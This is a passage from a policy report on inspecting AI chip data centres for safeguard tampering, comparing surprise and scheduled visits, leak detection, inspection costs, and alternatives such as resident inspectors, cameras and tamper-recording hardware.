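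Anti-doping authorities also use the athlete biological passport, which tracks blood and other measurements over time to look for changes that remain after a drug has left the body. Inspectors could use trustworthy chip logs in the same way, to look for signs of tampering that has since been reversed.

### From many small firms to one operator

These studies give good reason to expect a chip operator to exploit a predictable schedule, but they are little help in estimating how much tampering surprise visits would catch. Their results are averages over many people and organisations, some of which never tried to anticipate an inspection, whereas a single well-funded operator might use every clue it had. The Los Angeles restaurant results, for instance, do not imply that surprise inspections would find 16 percent more tampered chips.

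Nursing homes also cannot change as completely as an operator that can restore its chips. Hiring and training staff takes time, and an inspection partly reflects the care that patients received in recent weeks, so the model's fully predictable inspections still save 79 percent as many lives as unpredictable ones. The benefit of surprise should be much larger for reversible tampering.

Penalties differ too. Drunk drivers in Rajasthan faced a maximum fine of about $50 for a first offence, and Chilean vendors risked two weeks' income. A chip company that could lose its whole business might be more cautious, but it could also spend far more to learn the inspection dates. None of the studies shows how a government would behave if it thought its security depended on tampering.

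The pollution study may be the best guide to when an operator would cheat. Counties responded most when they were close to breaking the limit, and a chip operator might likewise wait years to tamper with its safeguards, until it had a project worth the risk. A long run of clean inspections would then be weak evidence about whether the operator could foresee the next one.

### Checking whether visits have become predictable

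An inspectorate can look for signs that an operator is anticipating its visits, as Gandhi and colleagues did with nursing homes. To do this, it needs a measure of site activity between inspections, such as power use, chip restarts, gaps in the logs or the number of technicians on duty. The operator must not be able to alter this measure, or the check could miss the behaviour it is meant to find.

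The first comparison is between days soon after a visit and days long after one. With an average of 12 visits a year on a memoryless schedule, a site has about 102 days a year within 10 days of its last visit and about 189 days more than 20 days after it. Another visit is equally likely on any day in either group. If log gaps are much more common soon after visits, the operator may be tampering then because it believes inspectors will not return soon.

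A difference can have innocent causes. An operator might postpone maintenance while inspectors are on site and catch up afterwards, or inspectors might have asked it to repair something. The inspectorate should account for such work and see whether the difference remains. It can also check the operator's other sites on the same dates, since a software update would probably affect them too.

The second comparison is a test for leaks. If the dates are random and secret, nothing at the site should change just before inspectors arrive. A slow change as the weeks pass suggests that the operator is guessing from the time since the last visit, while a sudden change the day before suggests that somebody has warned it. Gandhi and colleagues studied this in nursing homes and concluded that the homes were mostly responding to the general risk of inspection rather than to tip-offs about exact dates.

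Suppose that a site restarts many of its chips on 5 percent of days for ordinary reasons, and that restarts on different days are independent. The table shows the probability that such restarts would fall by chance on the day before several of 12 visits.

| Visits with a mass restart the day before | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | 12 percent |
| 3 of 12 | 2 percent |
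| 4 of 12 | 0.2 percent |

Three restarts would be worth investigating but would not prove a leak. If the inspectorate ran this check on ten honest sites, it would have an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one site with three or more restarts.

Restarts may also come in clusters, which would make these probabilities wrong. To account for this, the inspectorate can use its own lottery to draw thousands of imaginary schedules for the same year, then count how many have visits following a mass restart at least as often as the real visits did. If almost no schedules do, chance is a poor explanation for the real pattern.

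The same approach can help interpret missing records. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether shutdowns of more than 1,300 American pollution monitors coincided with air quality alerts, which local governments issue when they expect high pollution. They found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that seemed to shut down strategically. For chips, inspectors could check whether logs tend to fail when the operator has most to gain from tampering, such as when it is falling behind a competitor or has just received a large order.

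An operator that knows about these checks could try to defeat them by ignoring the leaked dates, but then the leak would not help it. It could also restart its chips on many other days to disguise the restarts before visits, though each extra restart would interrupt its own work. But if it can restore its safeguards by software without leaving a record, the checks will find nothing even when the operator knows every date.

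If the inspectorate finds a suspicious pattern before visits, it can tell fewer people the dates and see whether the pattern stops. It could also give different officials different false dates. If the site prepared for one of those dates, the inspectorate would know where to look for the leak.

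## What short-notice access costs and what could replace it

To keep inspection dates secret, an inspectorate needs inspectors who can leave on any day, and the operator needs staff who can admit them whenever they arrive. Some of the resulting costs are easy to estimate in money, but risks such as an inspector copying a secret AI model are not.

### What the inspectorate pays for

The IAEA's budget gives a rough idea of what visits cost. The agency has €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026 (IAEA, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). It made nearly 3,000 visits in 2025 (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026), which works out to about €57,000 a visit. That figure includes laboratories, equipment and analysts at headquarters as well as travel and inspectors' time.

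At that rate, 12 visits a year to one data centre would cost about €690,000. This is a small sum compared with the value of the hardware. If each chip cost $30,000, a site with 100,000 chips would hold $3 billion worth of them.

Inspectors spend most of their working year away from the sites. The IAEA has more than 275 inspectors and reported 14,302 days in the field for 2023, or about 50 per inspector. New inspectors take a six-month introductory course, which 11 people completed in the year to June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

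Random dates require more inspectors than a fixed timetable, because several visits can fall due at once. Suppose ten sites each get an average of 12 visits a year, and each visit keeps a team of two busy for three days (all invented numbers). On a fixed timetable, one team on duty at a time could make all 120 visits. With memoryless dates, where the chance of a visit is the same every day regardless of when the last one was, the inspectorate would need four teams on call to have one free for about 98 percent of visits. Allowing for weekends and holidays, that means about 13 inspectors instead of three or four.

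The inspectorate could save money by having fewer teams and postponing some visits, but an operator with several sites could then count the teams at its gates and work out when none was left to visit the others. Sharing teams among more sites is a safer way to save. If one base could reach a hundred sites, 18 teams would be enough, compared with 40 if each group of ten sites had its own teams.

### What the operator pays for

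During an inspection, the operator has to provide escorts and loses the use of the chips being tested. The cost of that lost use depends on how much of the site has to stop. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and inspectors sample 60 chips, each in a different rack. Shutting down only the 60 four-chip trays for a day costs the operator about $11,500. Shutting down all 60 racks, with 72 chips in each, costs about $207,000, and shutting down a whole site of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million. An agreement that lets other jobs keep running therefore saves an honest operator more than one that halves the number of visits.

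Taking chips away for testing may also be tolerable. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that data centres already replace chips that fail, and cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45 percent a year needed physical replacement. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year. Taking 60 chips on each of 12 visits a year would remove another 720, so it would be better to test most chips on site and send only suspicious ones to a laboratory.

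Secrets are harder to protect than operating time, because the inspectorate could compensate an operator for idle chips but could not undo a leak. While a chip is working, its memory may hold customers' data and part of a model's *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who copies all the weights has the model. At a military site, even the number of chips and the layout of the building could help an enemy.

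### Trading visits against holding periods

An operator that keeps evidence for longer needs to accept fewer visits. The table lists the four pairings that Boyer and colleagues compared for their enrichment plant, each meant to catch a falsely declared uranium cylinder about half the time. The last column applies their formula for undeclared cylinders to ones connected to the plant for 19 days.

| Random visits a year | Holding period | Days per visit | Inspection days a year | Chance of catching undeclared production |
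|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 5 | 30 | 28 percent |
| 10 | 20 days | 3 | 30 | 43 percent |
| 14 | 14 days | 3 | 42 | 54 percent |
| 18 | 11 days | 2 | 36 | 63 percent |

Six visits would mean the fewest journeys for inspectors, but the operator would have to keep each cylinder for 32 days before using or shipping it, which Boyer and colleagues thought operators would probably not accept. Eighteen visits would free the cylinders after 11 days, but would require more journeys than the IAEA would want. They therefore preferred 10 to 14 visits.

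The last column supports the upper end of that range. A holding period doesn't help inspectors find a cylinder that the operator never declared, so ten visits would meet the goal for false declarations but not for undeclared production.

The random visits would replace existing ones. At the time, inspectors came every month on scheduled dates to check the plant's uranium accounts, and made separate unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. Under the proposal, the operator's daily declarations would already contain the figures for the accounts, so inspectors could check them on any day and enter the centrifuge halls on the same trip. Only the annual inventory would keep its fixed date. Boyer and colleagues expected this to take about as much inspection effort as before, or slightly more. Inspectors would make more quick measurements but take about the same number of samples for laboratory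 analysis, which costs more.

A chip inspectorate could make the same exchange. Suppose it pays for 12 announced visits a year to count chips, check seals and collect logs. If it kept one announced visit for the annual inventory and made the other 11 on random dates, its chance of catching 10 days of reversible tampering would rise from zero to about 26 percent, provided effective notice was shorter than the time needed to undo the tampering. It would make the same number of trips but would have to pay for teams on standby.

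Holding periods should be cheaper for data centres than for enrichment plants. A uranium cylinder is the plant's product, so holding it delays a sale, whereas a data centre would mostly hold records and broken parts. With 450 failed chips a year, a 90-day holding period would keep about 111 in storage at a time. The operator could therefore accept a long holding period in return for fewer visits. But this works only for tampering that leaves evidence the operator can hold. Inspectors would still need to visit often enough to deter other tampering.

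### What operators object to and what concessions give away

The objection about spying is serious, especially for a state that expects an attack. After the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) said it was ready to discuss new inspection arrangements that addressed Iran's security concerns, as long as they stayed within the existing safeguards agreement. It also said it would continue to give advance notice of inspections at undamaged sites. For chips, advance notice would be too large a concession, because it could give the operator time to reverse any tampering before inspectors arrived.

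A common reply to fears of spying is *managed access*, in which the host limits what inspectors see but still lets them check what they came to check. The Additional Protocol allows this to protect commercial secrets, among other things. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. Copying that rule for data centres would be a mistake, because logging off or restarting a computer may be enough to undo software tampering.

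A safer rule would let the operator clear a chip's memory only after the chip had sent its signed report. The operator's staff could then handle the server while inspectors watched. This would protect the weights, but an operator able to forge the report could erase the remaining evidence when it cleared the memory.

Inspectorates can also promise to keep secrets. The IAEA gives staff confidential information only if they need it, and keeps the more sensitive material on computers isolated from the internet. It also reports that cyber threats are growing steadily more sophisticated. A chip inspectorate would be safer if it took away only digital fingerprints of records and left the records on site. But its analysts could not then go back to the records years later, when they knew better what to look for.

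Limits on where inspectors can go can weaken inspections much more. An operator might ask to keep inspectors out of the halls where it does military work. If those halls held a tenth of a site's 100,000 chips, they would have enough chips for the whole 12-day training run from the earlier illustration. Inspectors could accept strict rules about what they do in a hall, but they should be able to choose any hall.

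Operators may also fear that inspectors will use repeated visits to harass them. Arms control treaties limit this risk with annual quotas. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and the INF Treaty allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year at first and 10 later. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows no more than two routine inspections a year at a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals. These quotas would be low for chips. If a country had ten data centres and accepted 18 visits a year in total, random visits would have only about a 5 percent chance of catching 10 days of tampering at one of them. The chance would be even lower if the operator counted visits and waited to tamper until the quota was used up.

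It would be better to limit the size of each visit. A cap of 60 chips and one working day would weaken inspections only slightly if notice was short, since 60 chips are usually enough to find a large violation. The day would have to start when inspectors reached the chips, or the operator could use it up by delaying them at the gate. The inspectorate could also pay the operator for the time its chips stood idle. Payment is one of the safest concessions because it gives a violator no extra time to restore its chips.

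Safety is similarly easy to deal with. Inspectors need to know about high voltages and cooling systems, but they can take a safety course once a year at another site and bring the certificate. If they have to take it on arrival, a violator gets several more hours to undo any tampering.

A state that objects to foreign inspectors on its territory may prefer to send chips to a neutral site. Avellar and Grunewald describe a version for export controls, in which the US government would request particular chips by serial number and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby embassy, consulate or trade office. This is a good test of whether a chip is still in the country, but it could easily miss reversible tampering because the owner could restore the few requested chips before shipping them. To prevent this, a local official would have to seal each server holding a requested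 chip before the owner learned of the request.

### On-site and remote checks for exported chips

Avellar and Grunewald looked for ways to verify chip exports that the United States could put in place within about a year. They rated six ways to check where chips are:

| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
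| Fixed cameras watched remotely | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during setup |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return chips | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location estimated from signal delays | High | Not invasive |

One paper concludes that on-site inspections work well but take too much labour and money to be routine. It suggests checking signal delays first, using video for periodic confirmation, and reserving visits for high-risk exports or cases where something looks wrong. The signal check times a chip's replies to servers in known places, and would cost less than $1 million for firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Remote video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake.

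These ratings concern smuggling, so they do not carry over directly to tampering. A chip with its safeguard switched off can still pass a location check. Inspectors who came only when remote signals looked wrong might therefore never visit, so an inspectorate looking for reversible tampering would have to make some random visits even when every remote check was normal.

Avellar and Grunewald would allow unannounced inspections but have the company first upload its inventory, a rack map and the names of its escorts. Requesting these documents would warn the company that inspectors were coming. The company could instead keep them up to date all year, so that inspectors wouldn't need to request them before a visit.

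Visits can fail even when inspectors are only looking for missing chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly put manufacturer's labels and serial numbers on non-working copies of servers to replace machines that had already gone to China. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should check the identity of the people they meet and test that the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald add that a powered-on chip could prove its identity cryptographically, which is stronger evidence than a label.

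The Commerce Department's export control bureau lacks the staff and money to make many visits itself, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited private auditors could do some of the work. For surprise visits, the bureau should assign the auditors and collect their fees from the operator, because an auditor whom the operator chose and paid directly would have a reason to warn it of the visit.

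### Four ways to spend the same money

The €690,000 that would buy 12 visits a year could instead pay for resident inspectors, cameras or better hardware. The best option depends mainly on how long it takes to undo the tampering.

More surprise visits are useful if undoing the tampering takes at least a day. They also suit an inspectorate with many small sites, because one team can cover them all and the number of visits can vary with the risk. If five visits a year are enough to deter an operator, the annual cost is about €290,000.

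Resident inspectors cost less than surprise visits when a site needs frequent checks. The IAEA's verification budget comes to about €200,000 for each of its almost 850 safeguards staff. Keeping one inspector on site every day of the year takes two people, so it would cost about €400,000 a year, as much as seven visits. Shavit estimates that two inspectors could check at least 2,000 chips a year, or five to six a day. If 10,000 of 100,000 chips stayed tampered with for 10 days, these daily checks would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding one, compared with 17 percent for seven surprise visits a year.

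A resident inspector would have to reach each chip before a technician could restore it, so the operator must not know in advance which chip is next. An operator that could disable and restore its safeguards within one night could tamper while the inspector slept. Round-the-clock cover would take five inspectors and cost about €1 million. Resident inspectors may become too friendly with the staff or take bribes, so the inspectorate should rotate them. Having them work in pairs would give more protection but double the cost.

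The IAEA visited more than 1,380 facilities and other locations in 2024, far too many to station resident inspectors at each one. Resident inspectors make more sense for a few very large data centres.

Cameras and sensors can catch work that takes minutes or hours, including at night. A site with 100,000 chips in racks of 72 has about 1,390 racks, roughly as many as the IAEA has cameras worldwide. If one camera could cover 20 racks, the site would need about 70 cameras. The equipment can be very reliable, and the IAEA reports that its surveillance, measurement and electronic seal systems are available more than 99.9 percent of the time. The IAEA also uses AI to review images at seven facilities in Canada, which greatly reduces the time inspectors spend on them.

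A busy data centre is harder to watch than a store of spent nuclear fuel. Technicians open racks for ordinary repairs, and it is hard to tell from camera footage whether they are replacing a broken chip or restoring a safeguard. The inspectorate would have to compare the footage with repair records and sometimes examine the chips. Boyer and colleagues also expected remote equipment to take over some checks, but still wanted inspectors present to make sure the checks were genuine.

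If an operator can undo tampering in seconds, the best purchase is hardware that permanently records intrusion, provided it also records firmware changes and the operator cannot erase the record. Inspectors could then read the record during announced visits. Using the hardware to replace 11 of the 12 visits each year for five years would save about €3.1 million, or €31 for each of 100,000 chips. The hardware could be worth more than that, because a reliable record would reveal tampering that the visits would probably miss. But a single undiscovered flaw could make the record useless on every chip at once, and chips already in use may not have the necessary parts.

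The table compares the four purchases at different restoration times, assuming that each works as intended.

| Restoration time | Best purchase | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Hardware with a permanent record | Nobody can reach the chips in time |
| Minutes to a few hours | Cameras and sensors, or inspectors on duty day and night | Inspectors based elsewhere would arrive too late |
| A night to several days, at a large site | Resident inspectors on day shifts | They can check some chips every day |
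| A day to several weeks, at many smaller sites | More surprise visits | The sites can share the same teams |

An operator with several ways to tamper would probably choose the one least well covered by the safeguards the inspectorate had bought. If visits made slow physical changes too risky, the operator would look for a software change instead. An inspectorate that could not yet get chips with permanent records should therefore reserve some of its budget to test how quickly operators could undo each kind of tampering.
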